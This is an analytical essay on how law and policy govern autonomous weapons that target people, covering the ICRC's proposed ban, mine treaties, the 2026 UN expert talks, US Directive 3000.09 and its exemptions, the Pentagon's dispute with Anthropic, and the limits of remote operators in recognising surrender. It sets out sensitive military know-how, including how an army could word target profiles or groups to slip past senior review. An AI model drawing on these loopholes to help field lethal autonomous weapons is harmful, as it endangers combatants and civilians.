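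The distinction between people and objects is harder to apply to a rifleman beside a mortar. The ICRC counts enemy weapons among the objects that are military by nature, so an autonomous munition could target the mortar and kill him as well. If he is already wounded, the rule against excessive harm does little to protect him, since it covers harm to civilians.

If an army could set the target profile to "rifle" and claim to be attacking objects, it could easily evade a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. The sensible answer is to treat a profile as representing people if it matches things that people normally carry or wear. A mortar would still count as an object under this test, even though destroying it will often kill its crew.

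The ban would miss attacks like the one on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software on board, in the wreckage of the Russian drone. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, and the death toll later rose to three.

If the software did aim at the propane tanks, the ban on targeting people would not have applied, but the ICRC's restrictions would have, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature and civilians were there.

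Russia could still argue that the drone was not autonomous, because its operators had chosen the station and the software may only have chosen which part of it to hit. Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on whether the "target" was the station or the tanks. Asking the operators to confirm the strike might not have saved anyone either, since they had already sent the drone to a place where civilians buy fuel.

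### What the mine treaties do and do not show

States have made a similar distinction between people and objects before, in the law on mines. In 1996 they tightened the rules on mines in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 1997 many of them banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The 1997 treaty bans mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, but not those that a vehicle sets off, which remain subject to the protocol and the general law of war.

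The treaty therefore defines a banned mine by what triggers it rather than by whom it kills. An anti-vehicle mine can destroy a bus full of civilians and still fall outside the ban. This supports the ICRC's claim that states can treat anti-personnel weapons separately, but it also shows that a ban defined this way can leave many deaths uncovered.

The treatment of Claymore mines, which fire steel balls in one direction, comes even closer to requiring confirmation. States generally read the 1997 treaty as allowing a soldier to fire one by remote control but banning the use of a tripwire, which lets the victim set it off. The mine's legality therefore depends on whether a soldier decides to fire it. The treaty does not require the soldier to look carefully first, so it has the same gap as the ICRC's ban.

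The comparison with mines has limits. Mines did much of their harm because they stayed in the ground and killed farmers and children years after the fighting. A drone with an hour of battery life cannot do that unless it leaves an unexploded warhead behind. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia. A rule that most states accept in peacetime may lose support when some of them expect an invasion.

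### How the UN text lost its human review clause

The UN experts' draft of July 2026 did not contain the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. In August the ICRC (2026) asked them to add it, while calling the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text.

The negotiators considered a provision closer to confirmation, which would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack, according to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS of a Washington Post report of 26 September. The Post reported that the United States and Russia forced the provision's removal, citing documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the closed talks. The State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to the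 newspaper's questions.

As IANS paraphrases it, the clause covered military targets in general, so it was broader than a confirmation rule for people. Read literally, it could have required a ship's crew to review every incoming missile. It may also have been weaker than a confirmation rule, because an officer could claim to have reviewed a target after reading a file days before the attack, without approving the strike itself.

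The talks fit the Post's account, though they don't prove every detail. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft. He had already deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He then moved four paragraphs, including those on the human role, to an informal session that evening, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland called the draft a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

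On the final day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' opposition had put an agreement in doubt. After the UN switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to IANS. The experts then adopted the revised text by consensus.

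At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that the text had lost important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. Neither country named the delegations responsible.

#### The reasons the two delegations gave

In open session, the United States and Russia gave only general reasons for wanting changes. The American delegate said on 3 September that the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear when something was not a legal principle. He added that states were party to different treaties. A US lawyer could well have objected to the review clause on this basis, because existing law requires attackers to verify targets but does not expressly require a human to review each target that software identifies.

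That objection is less convincing here than it would be against a summary of existing law, because the experts were asked to draft elements of a possible new instrument, which can contain new duties. Both countries had resisted this for some time. In March, ThePrint carried a Reuters report that they opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient.

Russia objected more broadly. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. A compulsory review of targets would take part of that decision away from them.

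#### What the September text still requires

The text still requires human control and judgment to comply with the law, and restricts weapons that cannot operate within it. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the text also requires people to be able to understand how a weapon's use and anticipated effects vary with the circumstances. This requirement still addresses part of the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons, although the text no longer uses the word "predictable".

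It is much less clear that anyone has to look at the person a weapon is about to kill. Italy said that people can exercise human judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Turkey said for the record that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised earlier, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day. On that reading, a commander who sends a munition to find "persons" in a rectangle could argue that he exercised control when he drew the rectangle.

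IANS reports that Human Rights Watch pointed to two further cuts. The text no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, and it now refers only to humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. A ban along the ICRC's lines would have to cover design again. The narrower legal framework also gives less protection to someone facing an autonomous gun at a border in peacetime, where human rights law matters most.

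#### The November Review Conference

Before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead extended the experts' talks through 2027 and 2028, with a mandate to work on applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons and on other possible measures.

A News reported that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC's legal argument clearly fits the mandate for the talks, but the argument from dignity fits less well.

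Supporters of a treaty could also pursue one outside the weapons convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the Assembly does not need consensus. The states that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 did so outside the convention, which had only restricted them. Their treaty was much stronger, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

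## Human targets in US Directive 3000.09

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whereas the Pentagon lets senior officials approve them under Directive 3000.09. The directive binds the US armed forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The first version was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

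Neither version of the directive bans autonomous attacks on people or requires a human in the loop. Under both, named senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon meant to attack people, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

### How the directive classifies weapons

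The 2023 version keeps the 2012 definitions almost unchanged. An autonomous weapon that an operator can stop still counts as autonomous, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

These terms are disputed even in Washington. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

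The directive's semi-autonomous category depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Suppose a drone carries software that could pick out soldiers by itself, but the army plans to use it only against targets that an operator has chosen. The chair of the UN talks would probably call it autonomous, because he goes by what a weapon can do. Under the directive, the army could call it semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Commanders would need specific approval to use it in any other way, but the army would already own the drone by then.

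The directive also excludes some systems that matter a great deal for human targets. It does not apply to mines or to systems that are not weapons, which presumably include software that recommends people as targets for an officer to approve.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions of the directive require designers to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but neither defines "appropriate". The rule applies to the design of the weapon, so it ensures that people can use their judgment but does not specify when they must.

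Before formal development, reviewers must verify that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". That phrase, added in 2023, makes it clearer that reviewers could decide judgment during planning is enough.

The directive provides for human input during an attack in one situation, when a weapon can't complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. The weapon must then stop or get further input from the operator. Encountering a person does not trigger this requirement.

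In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's published text does not support this. The claim is much easier to defend if the official meant that a human always decides to switch the weapon on, but by that standard a mine also has a human in the loop.

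### Which weapons avoid senior review

The 2023 version exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, as long as the military does not intend any of their modes to be autonomous. Their targets can be people.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack "materiel targets" to defend bases with people in them, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board. The attack must be "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack, which means that it leaves very little time to react or tries to overwhelm the defences with numbers. The weapon may be somewhere else and defend the base or ship through a network.
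3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. These weapons do not need a supervising operator.

Exempt weapons are still subject to the ordinary rules on procurement, testing and legal review, but they don't need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials.

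#### From "humans" to "materiel"

The 2012 version had no exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Its exemption for defending crewed ships and bases was also worded differently, letting the military use supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

That phrase only limited an exemption, though out of context it looks like a ban on autonomous attacks on people. A supervised gun that selected human targets lost the exemption and, under another paragraph, had to go to senior officials, who could approve it. The wording may help explain why the four-star general mentioned earlier believed that attacks on people needed a human in the decision.

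The 2023 directive replaced the phrase with "materiel targets". People are not materiel, so a weapon that selects them still does not qualify for the exemption. The new wording is tidier because it defines what the exemption covers instead of what it leaves out, but it also removed the directive's only explicit mention of humans as targets. Someone who reads only the 2023 text could easily miss that the rule concerns people.

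In both versions, the exemption seems to cover objects with people inside. If a dozen crewed speedboats rush a warship, its supervised guns can attack the boats without senior review, even though this would kill the crews. The ICRC's limits would also require the boats to be military by nature.

#### Defending machines

The 2023 directive added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. Before that, a supervised autonomous gun on an uncrewed boat needed senior approval even if it shot only at drones, because the boat had no crew to defend. The change makes sense for a navy that wants to send uncrewed boats into waters where the enemy has cheap drones.

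The new exemption is looser than the one for crewed ships. It does not require the defence to be local, or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Read literally, it would allow a supervised weapon to fire on a crewed patrol boat to save an uncrewed one, even if no senior official had reviewed the weapon. Military lawyers might well object to a particular use, but they would have to base the objection on the law of war or the rules of engagement.

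### What the senior officials check

An autonomous weapon for attacking people does not fit any of the exemptions, even if an operator supervises it and the force is non-lethal. Before formal development, it needs approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

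Formal development generally starts after the preliminary design review, so engineers can experiment with early versions of such a weapon before any of these officials has to approve it.

At the development stage, the officials check the following, among other things:

- The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment.
- The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or gets more input from the operator.
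- The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to "non-targets".
- The developers have plans for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before the military fields a weapon, the officials look at test results, training and a full legal review. They also check that the military has a way to monitor changes that could make the weapon fail.

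None of the criteria mentions surrender or wounds. A soldier with his hands up might count as a "non-target", but the directive doesn't define the term. The legal review is a better safeguard because it must cover the law of war, which protects people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. However, lawyers review a type of weapon before it is used in war, so they can reject a gun that cannot recognise surrender but cannot check whether a particular soldier has surrendered.

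An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change enough to take it outside the original approval. An army with approval for an autonomous munition against tanks, for example, would need a new review before adding "persons" to the munition's target profile.

#### The waiver

Any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The review probably matters most in urgent cases, since an army losing a war has the strongest reason to field an autonomous weapon against infantry before testing it properly.

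Under the 2012 directive, the waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version dropped that restriction, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still obliges the armed services to conduct legal reviews. Lawyers should therefore still review a weapon when the waiver is used, although senior officials would no longer have to verify that they had.

### What an operator has to select

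The directive affects human targets largely through its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. If an operator selects the person to be attacked, the weapon does not need senior review, however automated the rest of the strike is.

Software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones he has selected, choose when to fire and steer the munition. The operator only has to keep control over the decision to select targets. The 2012 glossary defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, whereas the 2023 glossary calls it the "identification" of a target for engagement. The change may be purely stylistic, but "identification" is the worse word because it blurs the difference between noticing a soldier and deciding to attack him.

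The directive does not specify how long the operator must look at the person, how good the camera must be, or how recent the selection must be. Clicking on a box that software has drawn around a man would presumably count as selecting him, and so would choosing him from a file on the morning of the attack.

#### Groups

An operator may also select a "specific target group". The 2012 version used the phrase without defining it, so a commander could have argued that all enemy tanks of one model were a specific group. The 2023 definition rules this out by requiring a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a class or type of target.

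This is a useful restriction, but the 2023 text also describes the group as one of "potential targets", which suggests that the weapon may choose among its members. It may not matter which tank a missile hits, but if an operator selected a squad of ten soldiers, the software would choose which soldier to attack. The definition's examples are all aircraft, tanks and ships, so the drafters may not have had people in mind. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is not limited to materiel, and nothing in the definition excludes a squad.

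It is also unclear who belongs to a group once its members move. If two medics join the squad after the operator selects it, the weapon may be unable to tell them from the others.

#### When the link drops

The 2012 version explicitly required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft would not select and engage new targets by itself if the craft lost contact with its operator. The weapon could still finish an attack on a person an authorised operator had already selected.

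The 2023 version omits that sentence, but the limits of the semi-autonomous exemption partly fill the gap. If the military intends a drone to choose its own targets when jammed, the drone has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption and needs senior review if it attacks people.

Senior officials could approve semi-autonomous weapons that fell outside the exemptions in the 2012 rule, so it was not an absolute ban either. But engineers could tell from its wording what to build, whereas now they have to work it out from the definitions. The change is unfortunate because drones in Ukraine often lose their communications links.

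### Three weapons and the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. At the top, a weapon can go straight to ordinary procurement if senior officials have already approved something substantially similar, or if the military intends to use it only semi-autonomously. Other weapons must fit one of the remaining exemptions or go to the officials for review. The hypothetical examples below assume no earlier approval.

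#### A ship's missile defence

A warship's gun detects incoming missiles and fires at them unless a sailor stops it. The gun is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, but it needs no senior review because a sailor supervises it, missiles are materiel, and it defends a crewed ship against a time-critical attack.

If the navy adds a setting that detects and shoots swimmers near the hull, the gun no longer targets only materiel. The navy must get senior approval for the new setting, even though the sailor can still press a button to stop the gun.

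#### A sentry gun against infantry

An army might put a gun on the edge of a base to stop enemy soldiers. If the gun fires only when a guard selects a soldier and presses a button, and it has no automatic setting, it is semi-autonomous under the directive and does not need the directive's senior review.

Suppose instead that the gun fires by itself under the guard's supervision. The base is full of people, and a rush by a hundred infantrymen could reasonably count as a saturation attack. The gun still does not qualify for the exemption, because infantrymen are not materiel. A painful heat beam wouldn't qualify either, since the exemption for non-lethal weapons also covers only materiel targets.

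The senior officials must therefore review the gun. If they approve it twice, the army can field it, and it can kill people without a human approving each target. A gun with both manual and automatic settings needs the same review.

#### A munition that locks on after launch

An operator sees a squad by a tree line and launches a munition at them. The munition's seeker, the sensor that finds the target, switches on only near the end of the flight. Militaries use the term "acquisition basket" for the area the seeker can then search.

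The directive classes the munition as semi-autonomous if the military's procedures "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the basket are those the operator selected. It sets no minimum probability. If the flight takes six minutes and the soldiers walk away at five kilometres an hour, they could be 500 metres from where the operator saw them. If the basket has a radius of 200 metres, the seeker may miss the soldiers and find a farmer instead. These figures are invented, but they show how much the classification depends on flight time, the size of the basket and who else is nearby.

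If the operator has not seen a squad but launches the munition at a tree line because soldiers are often there, he has selected only a place and a class of target. The munition is then autonomous, and it needs senior review because it attacks people.

### Arguments over the 2023 version

Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the new directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems they raise. Requiring more officials to approve a weapon does not address the objection that software should never choose which person to kill.

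Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association suggested in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) that officials seemed keen to speed up deployment. He told Breaking Defense that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Other experts told the outlet that the flow chart and a new working group had turned a vague process into a usable one.

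Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change", that it clarified the existing language, and that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. A favourable assessment in Lawfare also found little change in substance, but welcomed the clearer account of which systems need more scrutiny.

Horowitz and his critics agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a review is enough. A review can stop a badly tested weapon, and a manager who knows how to get approval has less reason to disguise an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. But a review protects people only as well as the officials and testers do their work, and once they approve a weapon, nobody has to consider the individuals it attacks.

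Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not consistently follow its own guidance on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment.

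The sample is small, includes tools that are not weapons, and concerns principles from a memo rather than the directive itself. Some projects were at an early stage. The results are still a poor sign for a safeguard that relies on internal discipline. The division that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the argument moved from the directive to the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon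 responded with what Liang describes as unprecedented coercive action against a major US technology firm.

An appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by the start of October, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The directive helps explain why Anthropic and the government could not agree on "lawful" as the standard. US policy allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them. Anthropic wanted a stricter limit, so a promise to follow the law and Pentagon policy would not have satisfied it.

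The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that might withdraw a system during a war. It can also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how their armies fight. But a contract that excludes one use from the start doesn't let the company turn off a weapon in battle. The exclusion also protects relatively few people, because the Pentagon can buy another company's model.

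### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide to the rules on human targets.

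The memorandum does not mention human targets or require human approval for strikes. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Giving an operator a stop button could meet that standard. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the Pentagon could decide that the senior review is one of them. Some of this may stay secret, because the memorandum also orders a classified annex.

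Another provision addresses the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and thinks the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

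Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned Hegseth a week later that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked the department six questions, including how it would stop enemies from manipulating the weapons to cause such incidents. He did not ask whether senior officials would still review autonomous weapons that target people under the new directive. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he favoured a law that would make humans central to decisions about force.

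Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. It wants a new command for autonomous warfare to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the new directive loosens the review, this command may be among the first to benefit.

### What Congress might write into law

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially bar the military from using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would put the directive's standard into law, though the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS.

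According to Liang, the draft bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also write the existing senior review into law and ban using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. On Liang's account, operators could veto conventional strikes, but the weapon would not have to wait for their approval.

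Another phrase in the draft, "ultimate human responsibility", also does not require confirmation, because a commander could be responsible for a strike that nobody had approved individually. The committee adopted a measure by Senator Mark Kelly that uses this idea of responsibility and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), writes the 2023 Pentagon policy into law.

The Senate draft would still be an improvement in one respect, because a defence secretary could not repeal a statute by issuing a new directive. The House version is weaker because it would require the Pentagon to update its policy while considering many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to the department. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but that office may be short of staff because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its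 funding by two-thirds.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's bill stalled after a vote to start debate failed on 14 July. By mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats will then control both chambers. Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, which based most of its rules on a bill he co-wrote.

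## Whether remote operators can recognise surrender or incapacity

The case for confirmation depends on a human noticing signs of surrender or injury that software misses. But an operator with only a video feed may miss them too, or may see them and approve the strike anyway.

### What a video feed shows

A person far from a drone's camera may be only a few pixels wide on the remote operator's screen. Suppose the camera has a 2-degree field of view and produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide. At 5 km, the picture covers about 175 metres from side to side (2 × 5,000 × tan 1°), so each pixel covers about 9 cm. A soldier's shoulders, roughly 50 cm across, would take up five or six pixels, and his arm would be about one pixel wide.

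Engineers have long judged such pictures by the Johnson criteria. In 1957 and 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, had volunteers look at scale models of targets through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. He measured the detail they needed in line pairs, each about two pixels wide on a modern screen. The table gives the detail an observer needs to succeed half the time, and the greatest distance at which the camera above would show that detail on a target 50 cm wide.

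| Task | Line pairs across the target | Pixels | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something is there | 1.0 | 2 | 14 km |
| Orientation: it is upright or lying flat | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 km |
| Recognition: it is a person, not a car | 4.0 | 8 | 3.4 km |
| Identification: it is a man, not a woman | 6.4 | 12.8 | 2.1 km |

At 5 km, the operator can detect the soldier but has less than an even chance of recognising him as a person from his shape. Johnson's tasks did not include telling whether someone had his hands up, which requires seeing an arm, and an arm is far thinner than the body. The camera would have to be within about 2.5 km for the arm to cover even two pixels.

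The Johnson criteria are only a rough guide. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, write that they no longer reflect current research, and that later models account for factors such as weather and what else is in the scene. They also found little testing of how much observers differ from one another. Operators have some advantages that the criteria omit, because movement catches the eye and people can infer a good deal from context, although inference also leads them to make mistakes.

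Zooming in shows more detail over a smaller area. With a field of view of half a degree, each pixel at 5 km covers just over 2 cm and a person's arm is about four pixels wide, but the picture is only 44 metres across. If a squad scatters, the operator must choose whom to watch. In *Kill Chain*, Cockburn quotes a veteran who compared one such view to looking at Google Earth through a straw.

A small drone can get much closer. At 30 metres, with an 80-degree lens and the same 1,920 pixels, each pixel covers about 2.6 cm, so the soldier's arm is three or four pixels wide and his shoulders are about 19. That should usually be enough to see raised hands. But a cheap attack drone may have a wider lens and send a coarser picture. With 640 pixels spread over 120 degrees, each pixel covers about 16 cm at 30 metres, which is worse than the large drone's picture from 5 km. The picture is three times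 as sharp at 10 metres, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second goes from 30 metres away to 10 in one second.

Darkness makes all this harder. Thermal cameras show differences in heat rather than colour, so an operator can't see that a flag is white or a dress is red. They also tend to have fewer pixels. One with 640 pixels across and the same 2-degree view would cover 27 cm per pixel at 5 km, leaving the soldier less than two pixels wide. He might still stand out as a warm dot against cold ground, but the operator couldn't see his hands.

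The video loses more information on its way to the operator, because software compresses it to fit a limited radio link, and compression tends to smear small moving details. The video also arrives late. According to Cockburn, the scene on a Predator pilot's screen in Nevada was usually two seconds old and sometimes five, and the pilot's commands took as long to travel back.

### What the operator has to look for

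Each of the signs that matters can be confused with something else:

- Raised hands are easiest to see from the side. From directly above, arms held straight up almost disappear into the head and shoulders, so a soldier would do better to stretch them out sideways, if he thought of it.
- A dropped weapon is hard to notice unless the operator has already seen the man carrying it. A Predator camera operator, watching Afghanistan from Nevada, said he could make out rifles only when people moved them, slung them over their shoulders or fired them.
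- A man lying still may be dead, unconscious, asleep or hiding from the drone. The unconscious man is protected, while an enemy soldier who is asleep or hiding is usually a lawful target. A thermal camera may show the same warm shape for all four, because a body takes hours to cool.
- A man crawling may be wounded and trying to reach help, or he may be moving to a better firing position. Several minutes of watching might settle it, if he drags a leg or leaves his rifle behind.

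A surrendering soldier can make his intention easier to see by stepping into the open, waving a sheet or walking towards the drone. An unconscious soldier cannot signal, so the operator has to infer that he is helpless from his failure to move or react. A confirmation rule will therefore probably protect people who surrender better than people who are incapacitated, even though Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects both.

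### When a surrender counts

Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, proposes a three-stage test for surrender. The person must take a positive action that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight. It must be reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the enemy to notice the offer to surrender. He must also submit unconditionally to his captor's authority.

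Distance makes it difficult for a drone crew to recognise surrender. A man who raises his hands to a drone 5 km away has signalled that he is surrendering, but he cannot tell whether the camera shows it. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I does not protect him if the crew had no reasonable chance of seeing his hands.

Poor video should not too easily excuse a mistaken strike, because armies decide which cameras to buy and how high to fly. They must also do everything feasible to verify a target before they strike. If flying lower for two minutes would show whether a man is holding a rifle, without much risk to the drone or nearby troops, a crew that stays high has a weak excuse for not checking.

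Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains why surrender is hard to recognise even with a good picture. The gestures vary between countries and kinds of unit, so an observer has to infer the soldier's intentions. On Sparrow's account, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent. The observer must also consider whether the soldier is pretending. Feigning surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a war crime that makes later surrenders less believable.

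Sparrow thinks machines will struggle to recognise surrender for years or decades, while humans have evolved an exceptional ability to read each other's intentions. But people normally do this from face, voice and posture, and a remote operator may see only a dozen pixels. Software using a drone's camera should be compared with an operator using the same camera, since that is the human alternative, rather than with a soldier standing ten metres from the person.

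Remote operators have an advantage over infantry when they are unsure whether a surrender is real, because they can usually wait. Infantry may have to walk into the open to accept a surrender, which exposes them to attack if it is false, so they have good reason to shoot when in doubt. An operator far behind the lines risks only the drone and can hold fire for longer, unless friendly troops are within the person's reach.

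Sparrow describes three possible standards of recognition for robots: matching what soldiers actually achieve, matching what soldiers would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or coming close to perfection. He leaves the choice open. The second is the natural standard for human operators, since the test in Article 41 is what an attacker should have recognised. But it gives a soldier little protection if an operator who makes every reasonable effort still sees only a blurred dot.

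Sparrow also considers making robots ask a human for permission to attack. He points out that if they don't ask before every attack, the human never sees the cases in which the robot has wrongly decided that nobody is surrendering. Requiring confirmation for all strikes on people meets that objection. His other objection, that such weapons are of little use when communications fail, concerns military effectiveness.

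Sparrow is more hopeful about weapons limited to targets that surrender in conspicuous ways. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Human operators should also find these signs easier to recognise. He considers infantry in towns and jungle the hardest case.

### Surrendering to an aircraft

On 22 February 2007 the crew of a US Apache helicopter near Baghdad reported that men they had just fired on wanted to surrender. The men had been involved in a mortar attack, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011). A military log published by WikiLeaks records the reply that the crew was cleared to engage and that, according to a lawyer, the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". The crew fired a Hellfire missile at the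 men's truck and missed. The men ran into a shack, which the crew destroyed with their superiors' approval, killing two.

The crew recognised the surrender, or at least thought they did, and asked what to do, so the first condition was met. The fourth was not met, because their superiors cleared the strike and the crew went ahead. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike, because the crew had human approval twice.

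Claude Bruderlein, a humanitarian policy specialist at Harvard, told the Bureau that the lawyer's advice was "ridiculous" and that protection does not depend on whether the attacker can take prisoners. He thought that, if the log was accurate, the crew and the officer who cleared the attack had committed war crimes. Mark Ellis, head of the International Bar Association, was more cautious in Channel 4 News' *Iraq's secret war logs surrender and die*. He saw prima facie evidence that called for an investigation and said the lawyer's distinction "doesn't sound right", but he approved of the pilot's decision to seek legal advice.

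Sparrow cites an opposing view from the military ethicist Stephen Coleman, who holds that nobody can surrender unless a unit is there to accept the surrender and take control of them. If people could stop an attack by raising their hands and then drive away, crews would soon stop believing them. Sparrow takes this problem seriously, but denies that being unable to take prisoners exempts an attacker from recognising surrender.

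Sparrow's argument is stronger. Article 41 already covers a man who raises his hands and then leaves, because he loses his protection if he tries to escape or does anything hostile. The crew can keep watching him. A rule that nobody can surrender to aircraft would let the crew kill a man who stayed where he was.

The Apache case is less clear-cut than the lawyer's advice. In the longer version of the log quoted by Common Dreams (2010), the men had got back into the truck and were heading north when the crew received clearance. An army could argue that they were escaping, but the log does not give that as the reason. If the crew had reported the men's intentions correctly, somebody should have asked whether they were fleeing capture or just the helicopter.

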